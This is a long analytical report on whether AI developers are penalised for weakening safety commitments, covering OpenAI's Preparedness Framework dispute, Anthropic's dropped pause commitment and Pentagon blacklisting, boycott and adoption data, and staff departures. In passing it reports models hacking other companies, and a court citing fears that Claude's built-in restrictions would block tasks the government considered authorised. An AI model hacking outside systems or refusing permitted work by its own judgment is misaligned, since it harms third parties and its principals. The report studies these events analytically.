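OpenAI disclosed more about its case, also in February 2026. It classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. On page 29 of its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

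OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it has no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. OpenAI disclosed the problem but denied that it was a breach, so the case falls between an open revision and a quiet lapse. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute before the model went on sale.

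Gallagher reports no fine, lost contract or resignation from the cases at xAI, Google and OpenAI. Her article covers compliance, not how customers or staff reacted, so it could have missed a penalty. But each company had an excuse: the model was only for coding, the release was experimental, or the rule meant something else. The survey experiments suggest that such excuses can work well even when nobody can check them. Critics did dispute these excuses, but only a few specialists would have followed the argument.

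### Clauses about what rivals do

A company can relax its safety rules without breaking a promise if the rules themselves allow it. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI may do this only if the change does not increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than those of others.

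Google had added a looser clause in February 2025, saying that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. The Index's reviewers also judged that Google had effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of the framework, and that Meta had backslid on its own commitments.

Both clauses were public revisions that anyone could read in the new documents. Such clauses can make developers more willing to promise, but outsiders must be able to check whether the excuse is real. OpenAI's conditions make abusing the clause somewhat harder, since the company must at least announce the change. But OpenAI itself decides whether its safeguards are still better than its rivals' and whether the overall risk has increased.

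The clauses become more dangerous when several companies have them. Suppose three developers each promise a safeguard unless a competitor goes without it. If one developer drops it, the other two may drop it too without breaking their promises. One of the Index's reviewers objected to this feature in all the developers' policies, and the institute warns of a "collective race to the bottom".

OpenAI and Google both added their clauses at least ten months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. Anthropic's decision therefore cannot have caused those two retreats, though it may have made further ones easier. These dates don't fit well with one reviewer's claim that Anthropic's retreat undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

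### Whether a reputation for safety predicts better conduct

If a good reputation makes broken promises more damaging, companies known for safety should keep more of their promises, and at first sight they do. Anthropic, which Gallagher describes as having the strongest safety reputation, came first in the Index and second in the White House study. OpenAI beat it in that study by one point out of 30, which is too little to matter when the two scorers had initially disagreed on about a quarter of all scores.

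But the Index isn't an independent test, because a company's grade partly measures its reputation among experts. The reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and they knew which company they were grading. Axios notes that several of them are prominent advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. One indicator is whether anyone at the company endorsed the institute's own October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

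Company size is another explanation. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are the members, and all can afford staff to write policies and reports. The forum also publishes guidance on meeting such commitments.

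Wang and colleagues found that the seven companies that signed first scored higher than the eight that signed two months later (69% against 44.6%). They suggest that the early signatories' practices already matched the promises more closely. However, Inflection, the only early signatory outside the forum, scored 36.7%. Some of the promises also made little sense for companies that mostly use other developers' models and have few model weights of their own to protect.

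Openness may explain even more. In the 2026 Index, the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, and the four that didn't took the bottom four. Answering the survey is itself one of the indicators, and it lets a company describe good practices that outsiders would otherwise miss. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor safety, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) attributes the gap between the leaders and the rest partly to limited disclosure.

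Mistral objects that the Index penalises companies that release their models openly, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That may be fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised.

### Whether trusted companies face more criticism

No one has published figures on how much criticism each developer receives per broken promise. Such figures would also have to account for the number of promises each developer makes. If one developer breaks four of 40 promises that outsiders can check, and another breaks two of five, the first has twice as many breaches for critics to write about, even though it kept 90% of those promises and the second kept only 60%.

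Some evidence, however, suggests that critics single out Anthropic. The institute found that four companies had weakened their pause pledges, but it specifically urged only Anthropic and Google to reverse course. The reviewer's remark about undermining safety frameworks referred only to Anthropic, but the institute's summary quotes it as if it described the whole group.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all banned military uses of their models and later reversed those bans. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers for its AI Safety Index explicitly weighed this issue only against Anthropic, although the company had kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. xAI, which promises to supply the military "without ideological constraints", did not receive similar criticism. Three companies failed the Index, but Krishan's (2026) headline, *The “Safest” AI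 Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, was about the company that ranked first.

Anthropic may have been criticized for reasons other than its reputation. The press had linked its model to a strike on a school in Iran that killed many civilians, and critics would probably have condemned any company over such a report. Anthropic's pause commitment was also stronger than its rivals', so it had more to retract. Gallagher calls Anthropic's case the most important of the four she discusses, "not because it's the worst", but because it reveals a weakness in laws that let companies write their own safety rules.

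Anthropic also stayed at the top of the table despite the harsher criticism. Customers may think better of the company if they see only the grades and worse of it if they read the commentary. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies and that more than half of them now take part. Participation shows that companies care about their grades, but answering a survey requires much less of them than delaying a model would.

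Scorecards and watchdogs may push companies in different directions. A company gets a better grade by publishing more, but it also becomes easier to catch breaking its commitments, as happened to xAI when it exceeded its own numerical limit. The Index's reviewers want every developer to adopt measurable thresholds like that one, and complain that most use qualitative ones. A company that wants good grades and few accusations could publish long, detailed documents with hardly any rules it could be caught breaking.

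## How customers reacted, from app users to the US military

A bad grade from experts costs a developer money only if someone who pays the developer notices. In late February 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) gave all kinds of customers a reason to pay attention. Many app users turned against OpenAI for signing a military contract, while the government punished Anthropic for refusing the same terms. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment the same week, and its customers showed no sign of minding.

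### The dispute by date

The US military began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts, which would have removed both limits.

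Most of the dates below come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic drops its pause commitment the same day |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses Hegseth's terms |
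| 27 February | President Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declares the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI makes its own deal hours later |
| 28 February | Uninstalls of OpenAI's ChatGPT app jump, and Claude reaches first place in Apple's US App Store |
| 2 March | OpenAI says it will amend its deal |
| 3–6 March | Hegseth makes the designation formal, and the Pentagon orders staff to remove Claude within 180 days |
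| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts |
| 26 March | A federal judge in California blocks Trump's order and one of the designations |

A supply-chain risk designation allows the government to exclude a company from defence contracts because its products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from subcontracting to it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which Anthropic's lawyers said was hard to reconcile with calling it a security risk.

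Anthropic was refusing two uses of its models, not military work in general. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

OpenAI said its contract ruled out the same two uses, but it had accepted the "all lawful" wording that Anthropic rejected, and critics doubted that the limits would hold. On 2 March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He said OpenAI would add wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans, and that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement to use its models. The company therefore changed its contract within three days of the backlash, but its employees were objecting too, so it is hard to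 say how much customers influenced the change.

### The litigation since March

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked both the designation under the first law and Trump's order to other agencies, as Fortune (2026) reported. Lin (2026) specified that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April, according to a brief that TechNet (2026) and other trade associations filed in support of Anthropic.

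On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It reasoned that a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during a war. The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its contracts even while Lin's order was in force.

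The courts also reached opposite conclusions in their final rulings. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had acted illegally, finding that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September, the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from carrying out tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it from doing some tasks for government users (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

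Judge Lin thought the government was punishing a critic, while Judge Katsas thought it was acting as a buyer worried about a product. Whichever judge was right, Anthropic could probably have avoided the penalty by giving up its two limits in February.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

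### What app users did

The best-known figure about the backlash against OpenAI is a 295% rise in US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app on Saturday 28 February, which means that almost four times as many Americans removed it as on the day before. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported the figure, which comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates how people use apps. The average daily change over the previous 30 days had been 9%, so the jump was far outside the normal range, but it doesn't directly measure what share of its users ChatGPT lost.

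Lee also found that daily uninstalls between 28 February and 3 March averaged three times their earlier level. If one American user in 1,000 removes the app on an ordinary day (an invented figure, since Sensor Tower published only percentage changes), then 12 users in 1,000 would have removed it over those four days instead of 4, an extra loss of 0.8% of ChatGPT's American app users. Some of the people who removed the app would have kept using the website or reinstalled the app later.

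The table shows the daily changes in the United States over the weekend of the deal.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users, Sunday 1 March | −5% | +8% |
| Apple App Store rank after the deal | 2nd | 1st |

Claude's downloads doubled in two days, and on Monday 2 March they passed ChatGPT's for the first time. Its in-app subscription revenue rose by 28% on the Friday and another 25% on the Saturday, so some of the new users were paying. Claude had ranked 124th in the App Store on 28 January.

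ChatGPT's American daily users were down only 2% from the week before, which suggests that most of the weekend drop was normal for a weekend. ChatGPT also had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude. On that Monday, daily users worldwide rose by 10% for Claude and 3% for ChatGPT. If the 60-to-1 ratio also holds for daily users, ChatGPT gained about 18 times as many users as Claude that day.

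One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775% on the Saturday, and there were more than 5,000 of them on the Monday. That number is tiny compared with the more than 900 million weekly users, including 50 million paying subscribers, that OpenAI reported on the day of the deal.

A campaign called QuitGPT organised the boycott. The campaign had started weeks before the Pentagon deal, in protest at a large donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group that supports Trump, and at the immigration authorities' use of OpenAI's technology. In early March it claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken part. That was its own count, and included people who had shared a post or signed up on its website as well as those who had cancelled a subscription. Even if all 1.5 million had been paying customers who cancelled, OpenAI would have lost 3% of its subscribers.

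### Whether the shift lasted

Sensor Tower's figures cover only the first few days after the deal, so they can't show whether the people who left ChatGPT stayed away. They also make the weekend look more like a turning point than it was, because ChatGPT was already losing share. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), from Apptopia, another app-data company, shows that ChatGPT's share of daily US users among the top seven chatbot apps fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026. Google's Gemini gained the most, doubling its share to 25%. Claude's share rose from about 1.5% in January to nearly 4% in February, and the dispute became a national story only at the end of February.

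Apptopia attributes Claude's success largely to better products and to advertising for the app, not to sympathy for a company in trouble with the government. Its best evidence is that Claude's churn rate, the share of users who stop using the app, fell from 55% in August to 36% in February. A political protest in the last days of February cannot explain an improvement that began the previous year, but it could explain much of that weekend's spike. Apptopia agrees that downloads accelerated as the dispute became public.

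Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, publishes a longer data series on businesses. Each month it calculates the share of American businesses on its platform that pay for each developer's products. The figures below come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) and *What drives AI adoption?* (2026), and from Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

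| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Change in points | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | +2.8 | 35.9% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | +4.9 | about 35% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | +6.3 | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | +3.8 | 32.3% |

In March, the month after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and the government blacklisted it, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose more than in any earlier month. But its monthly gains were already growing. If they had stayed at February's level, the share would have reached about 29% instead of 30.6%, so at most a small part of the rise could be a reward for standing up to the Pentagon. OpenAI barely lost any businesses in March, when the boycott was at its height. Its share fell by 2.9 points in April, late for a reaction to a deal signed in February. Businesses may take longer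 than app users to change suppliers, but Anthropic's products are at least as likely an explanation. According to VentureBeat (2026), the share of businesses paying Anthropic had quadrupled over the year.

Companies could have left Anthropic. Ramp economist Ara Kharazian argued in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* that OpenAI's coding tool does the same tasks more cheaply and that switching costs very little. So customer lock-in can't explain why Anthropic faced no visible penalty for dropping its pause commitment.

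### Why users punished OpenAI and not Anthropic

Claude reached first place in the App Store four days after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. If customers reliably punished broken promises, Claude's growth should have slowed.

Most customers probably never heard about the change, which Anthropic made by revising a long policy document. The revision came on the same day as Hegseth's ultimatum, so it shared the news with a Pentagon dispute that had a deadline, a furious president and two well-known chief executives on opposite sides. More people might have read about the revision and objected in a quieter month. Or hardly anyone might have cared, whatever the timing. The difference matters because a developer can choose when to announce a retreat but can't change how interested the public is in safety policies.

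The dispute may have improved Anthropic's reputation as well as distracting people. Anyone who first heard of Anthropic that week learned that it had held to a principle at great expense. A company that has just kept one promise so publicly can probably break a less famous one with less damage to its reputation.

Angry ChatGPT users also had a close substitute in Claude, whose maker had just turned down the terms that OpenAI accepted. A new feature let them bring over their saved information from other chatbots. A Claude user who cared about the pause commitment could leave in protest but could not switch to OpenAI or Google for a firmer promise, because both had already loosened their own policies. Some people who left ChatGPT may have wanted any alternative, not Claude in particular. Gemini's American downloads rose by 9% over the same two days, compared with a usual daily rise of 2%, although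 Google had no part in the dispute.

Above all, the two companies had done different things. Users who left OpenAI seem to have objected mainly to the deal, so most of the penalty was apparently for the policy itself rather than for breaking a promise. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and no sizable boycott followed. People reacted two years later, when the company signed a contract they could imagine leading to surveillance or killing. QuitGPT's earlier complaints, about a donation and about immigration enforcement, weren't about broken promises either.

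OpenAI's inconsistency may have added to the reaction. Shortly before signing the deal, Altman had said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so customers could see the deal as a betrayal as well as a bad policy. The download figures can't show how much each objection contributed.

Too much happened at once for the week to serve as an experiment. Within four days, Anthropic broke one commitment, kept another and received a great deal of free publicity from the president. Earlier that month, it had also run a Super Bowl advertisement mocking advertisements in chatbots. The people who switched apps were self-selected, and many were probably Trump's opponents, who had reason to favour any company he attacked. Even so, whatever penalty Anthropic's customers imposed for the dropped pause commitment was too small to show up against everything else.

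### The penalty for keeping a promise

The government was also a customer, and it punished Anthropic for keeping a commitment. The company had written two limits into its contracts and stuck to them when the government, its largest potential buyer, told it not to. The penalty was unusually severe, and the government had the power to draw other customers into it.

Hegseth implied that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the law let him restrict only the use of Claude in military contracts. Its chief executive said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. But a bank or software company that reads about a blacklist may not want to risk relying on Anthropic's reading of the law.

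Anthropic's executives described the results in sworn statements, which The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales* listed:

- More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about being associated with it.
- One partner replaced Claude with a rival's model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which ended Anthropic's hopes of more than $100 million in revenue.
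- Talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million in total ran into trouble.
- A financial technology company halved a $10 million contract and said that the "situation" with the Pentagon was the reason.

These customers were protecting themselves against the government's anger, and none is known to have objected to limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons. One powerful audience can make a penalty much larger than the loss of its own business by making other customers afraid to stay. Nothing similar happened to OpenAI, because no company had to fear trouble with QuitGPT for buying ChatGPT.

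These statements came from a company that had to persuade a judge it was suffering serious harm, so they are probably on the high side. By contrast, Ramp concluded from its data for the same month, March, that businesses had "shrugged it off". Both accounts could be true, because Ramp counts how many businesses pay Anthropic, not how much each one pays. A customer that cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million wouldn't lower Ramp's figure, and a few hundred new small customers could hide the loss of one large defence contractor.

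### Comparing the two penalties

The penalties can be put on the same scale only roughly. OpenAI's annualized revenue was a little over $20 billion at the end of 2025, and Anthropic's was about $14 billion in February 2026. The first row of the table assumes that every participant QuitGPT claimed was paying $20 a month and cancelled for a full year, which certainly overstates how many did. The other rows use estimates from Anthropic's executives.

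| Possible loss | Amount per year | Share of the company's annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: every claimed boycotter cancels | $360 million | Less than 2% |
| Anthropic: existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million | About 1% |
| Anthropic: all expected public-sector revenue | More than $500 million | About 4% |
| Anthropic: effect across the whole business | "Multiple billions", so at least $2 billion | 14% or more |

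Relative to revenue, Anthropic's direct loss was about as large as the most the boycott could have cost OpenAI, and the boycott must actually have cost a good deal less than that. The main danger to Anthropic was that other customers would follow the Pentagon, which largely did not happen, at least while Lin's order was holding back the wider measures. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus for the company's planned share sale, describes a profitable business with $131 billion on hand. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, but nothing links the slowdown to the Pentagon.

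The government's penalty against Anthropic has lasted much longer than customers' penalty against OpenAI. ChatGPT's uninstalls were still rising on 3 March, but by the end of that month OpenAI had about as many business customers as before. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic took effect in early March and was still in place in late November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus in October that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

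Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer because most of its revenue came from private businesses. Suppose a smaller developer earned half of its revenue from defence work and had the same two limits in its contracts. Refusing Hegseth's terms would have immediately put half its income at risk, and the extra app revenue from a week at the top of the App Store would not have replaced it. That developer would have a strong reason to accept "all lawful uses" from the start, without either limit.

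## How staff and investors reacted

Most of Anthropic's customers probably never heard that the company had dropped its pause commitment, but its researchers almost certainly did. The researchers also have more leverage than most customers, because a developer may need months to replace the person who runs its safety tests, while losing one subscriber has no effect on its business.

### Why researchers could be the strictest audience

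Few people know how to build the most advanced models, and developers pay them a great deal. In June 2025, Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. People with offers like that can easily afford to leave over a broken promise, and they take valuable knowledge to a rival. Some also joined partly because of the promise, so a breach removes one of their reasons for working there.

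But researchers usually own shares in the company, or will receive them only if they stay. A researcher who would forfeit $2 million in shares by leaving would forfeit $4 million if the company's valuation doubled. So a developer whose value is rising fast can break its promises with less risk of losing staff than a struggling one.

Others stay because they care about safety. A researcher may put up with a broken promise if they think that a less careful person would replace them, or that a less careful company would win the race.

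The most critical employees tend to leave first, so after each breach fewer people remain who would object to the next one. Hiring can have the same effect. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's newer recruits often came from product, sales and marketing, whereas many earlier employees had come from AI research or safety. A later breach might then cause few resignations even if the first had caused many.

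### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

The clearest case of safety researchers leaving a company after it apparently broke a promise to them is at OpenAI. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The same announcement invited people to apply for research posts.

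Six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI allotted it far less in quarterly budgets, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

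One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never defined how to calculate the 20%. If the company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it might have owed the team 20 units every year, or 20 units in total over four years, which could mean 5 a year or almost nothing until the fourth year. The pledge also covered only what OpenAI had secured by that date, so if its supply later grew to 1,000 units, 20 units would be 2% of the total. And OpenAI had promised the computing power to the problem of alignment, to which it expected "many teams to contribute", so it could have counted alignment work done elsewhere in the company.

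On the most lenient reading, OpenAI had until July 2027 to keep its promise, but it disbanded the team in May 2024, after less than a year. Sutskever announced his departure that week, and Leike resigned two days later. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

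The sources were anonymous, and some may have been angry with the company for other reasons, but Leike's public account supports theirs. The sources disagreed about what caused the shortage. Five said it got worse after OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, a decision Sutskever had voted for. Another said it had existed from the start. If the five are right, the shortage may have worsened partly because the team's leader had lost a power struggle.

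More safety researchers left over the following months. Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned in April because he no longer trusted the company's leaders. In August he told Fortune (2024) that the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This was a critic's estimate, and not everyone left in protest. John Schulman, another co-founder, moved to Anthropic that month to concentrate on alignment, but he said OpenAI's leaders had supported such research.

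The researchers' departures were a real penalty for OpenAI, because several went to competitors. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded his own company. It is less clear how much of the penalty was for breaking the promise rather than for the shortage of computing power itself. Leike would probably have objected to the shortage even if OpenAI had promised no computing power. But without the pledge, he and his colleagues would have had less reason to expect more, and some might never have joined the team.

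### The letter that brought Altman back

Six months before those resignations, OpenAI's staff had forced the company to reverse a much bigger decision. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

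The board's power over Altman was a kind of safety commitment. OpenAI had put a non-profit board in charge so that investors' interests could not override its mission of benefiting humanity. In June 2023, Altman said publicly that the board's ability to fire him was important. When the board fired him, nearly all the staff took his side.

Staff may still have cared about safety. The board did not say that it had acted over a safety dispute, and it explained so little that employees could reasonably think it had blundered. In their letter, they accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company". Even Sutskever signed it, having apologised for his part in the firing. One of the directors, Tasha McCauley, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the board's concerns included dishonesty and resistance to oversight (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

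Staff also had a financial reason to sign. OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. One employee admitted that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". Wccftech reported that some employees felt pressure to sign and that a former employee called the threat to join Microsoft a bluff. Both outlets relied on Business Insider's interviews with a few unnamed people, which don't show how many of the 747 signers felt this way.

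Investors wanted the same outcome and explored suing the board. Some considered writing their OpenAI shares down to zero, apparently to pressure the directors, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

The threat worked because 97% of staff made it together, and OpenAI would have been worth very little without them. The Superalignment team's 25 or so members were about 3% of a company that size. Their departure could slow safety research but could not stop OpenAI from releasing products.

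### Resignations and letters in 2026

Employees also objected to OpenAI's Pentagon deal in February 2026. Hundreds of people at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter backing the two limits that Anthropic had refused to drop. On 7 March, Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI, saying that domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons had deserved more deliberation (Oreskovic, 2026). OpenAI said she led hardware and operations within its robotics division, not robotics as a whole, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). She objected to the deal and the haste behind it, so her resignation is mostly evidence of a penalty for the policy itself. OpenAI had agreed to amend the contract five days before she resigned.

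Anthropic had seen few such public departures before Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team there, resigned in early February 2026, two weeks before the company dropped its pause commitment. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. His resignation can't have been a reaction to the announcement, although he may have known it was coming.

A much more widely read resignation came in September. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon thought that Anthropic's staff understood the dangers but felt "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected any rival to be less responsible. Two senior safety researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed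 with parts of this. One, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

Coxon objected to the race itself, not to a particular broken promise. Hubinger's response is more revealing about how staff react, because it shows that someone can believe a company's work might kill everyone, say so in public, and keep working there. An employee with that view will stay while the company weakens many of its policies if the alternative is to leave the field to rivals.

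According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), Coxon's letter had more than 100 million views within days and united three senators with very different views on AI behind one bill. A departing employee may therefore affect a company more through politicians than through the loss of their work.

The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) also appealed to the government. Its signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, so it had some support from company leadership.

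Even so, the statement may have had some effect. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, partly in response to employees' concerns, while they investigated incidents in which their models had hacked other companies. But the incidents gave the companies a strong reason to pause even without those concerns. OpenAI began training a more powerful model on 28 August, about a month after the statement.

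### When the company punishes the audience

Employees are the only audience the company can fire. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said the company had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator investigating one of the hacking incidents. OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

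Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, they wrote that they had followed the rules as they stood and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They also urged OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. In November, the company announced agreements with four evaluators, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It may have planned these agreements all along, so they can't be attributed to the letter.

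Outsiders can't tell which account of the firings is right, but employees can become more cautious without knowing. If conduct that seemed normal in September could get someone fired in October, a researcher who notices an unpublicized lapse has a reason not to disclose it. Other audiences would then lose their best-informed source.

OpenAI had previously used money to the same effect. Until May 2024, departing employees would forfeit their shares unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. This was one reason Kahn's sources wanted to remain anonymous. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and OpenAI released former staff from it. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman and then left, still held a stake that he valued at about $7 billion in 2026, according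 to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

### What retention figures can show

If staff punish developers for broken promises, companies with better safety records should keep more of their people. Widely quoted retention figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, fit this prediction. Its 2025 *State of Talent Report* put the share of recruits still at the company after two years at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for Google DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. It also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way.

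Safety is only one possible reason Anthropic kept its staff. The company's value was growing quickly, which gave employees a financial reason to stay. It was also much smaller than OpenAI, so it had fewer engineers who could move to OpenAI than the reverse. DeepMind kept almost as many of its people as Anthropic did, although its safety promises were considered much weaker at the time.

The figures also predate Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment, so they can't show its effects. A better test would compare departures among safety researchers and other engineers at the same company before and after a breach. Pay and the share price would affect both groups, so an increase in departures among the safety researchers alone would suggest a penalty. No developer has published the data needed for this comparison.

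### Funding after weakened promises

Investors have shown no visible sign of minding weakened safety promises. The table sets three retreats beside the valuations that investors gave the companies.

| Retreat | Valuation before it | A later valuation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI disbands the Superalignment team, May 2024 | $86 billion, late 2023 | $157 billion, October 2024 |
| OpenAI says it may relax its rules if a rival does, April 2025 | $300 billion, March 2025 | $500 billion, October 2025 |
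| Anthropic drops its pause commitment, February 2026 | $380 billion, February 2026 | Almost $2 trillion, the figure reported in September 2026 for its planned listing |

Anthropic announced its $30 billion funding round on 12 February 2026, before it dropped its pause commitment on 24 February. The round therefore doesn't show that investors didn't care about the commitment, although people sometimes cite it as proof. The later valuation is more relevant, though it was only an estimate of what the shares might fetch.

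A company's valuation can rise even if investors penalize it for breaking a promise. Suppose investors would have valued Anthropic at $2 trillion if it had kept its pause commitment, and the breach reduced that by 5%, to $1.9 trillion. The company would have lost $100 billion, more than OpenAI was worth in late 2023, but its valuation would still have risen fivefold since February. The penalty is the difference between the two valuations, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have been worth if it had kept the commitment.

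The share price might also stay the same because investors had never expected Anthropic to keep the promise once it became expensive. In a private company, an investor who dislikes a breach can decline to buy shares, so the valuation reflects the opinions of those who did buy.

Some investors may not think about safety promises. During the November 2023 crisis, Ibrahim Ajami of the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala told The Irish Times that a long-term investor looks for customers, partnerships, talent and a lasting advantage over competitors, but he did not mention safety.

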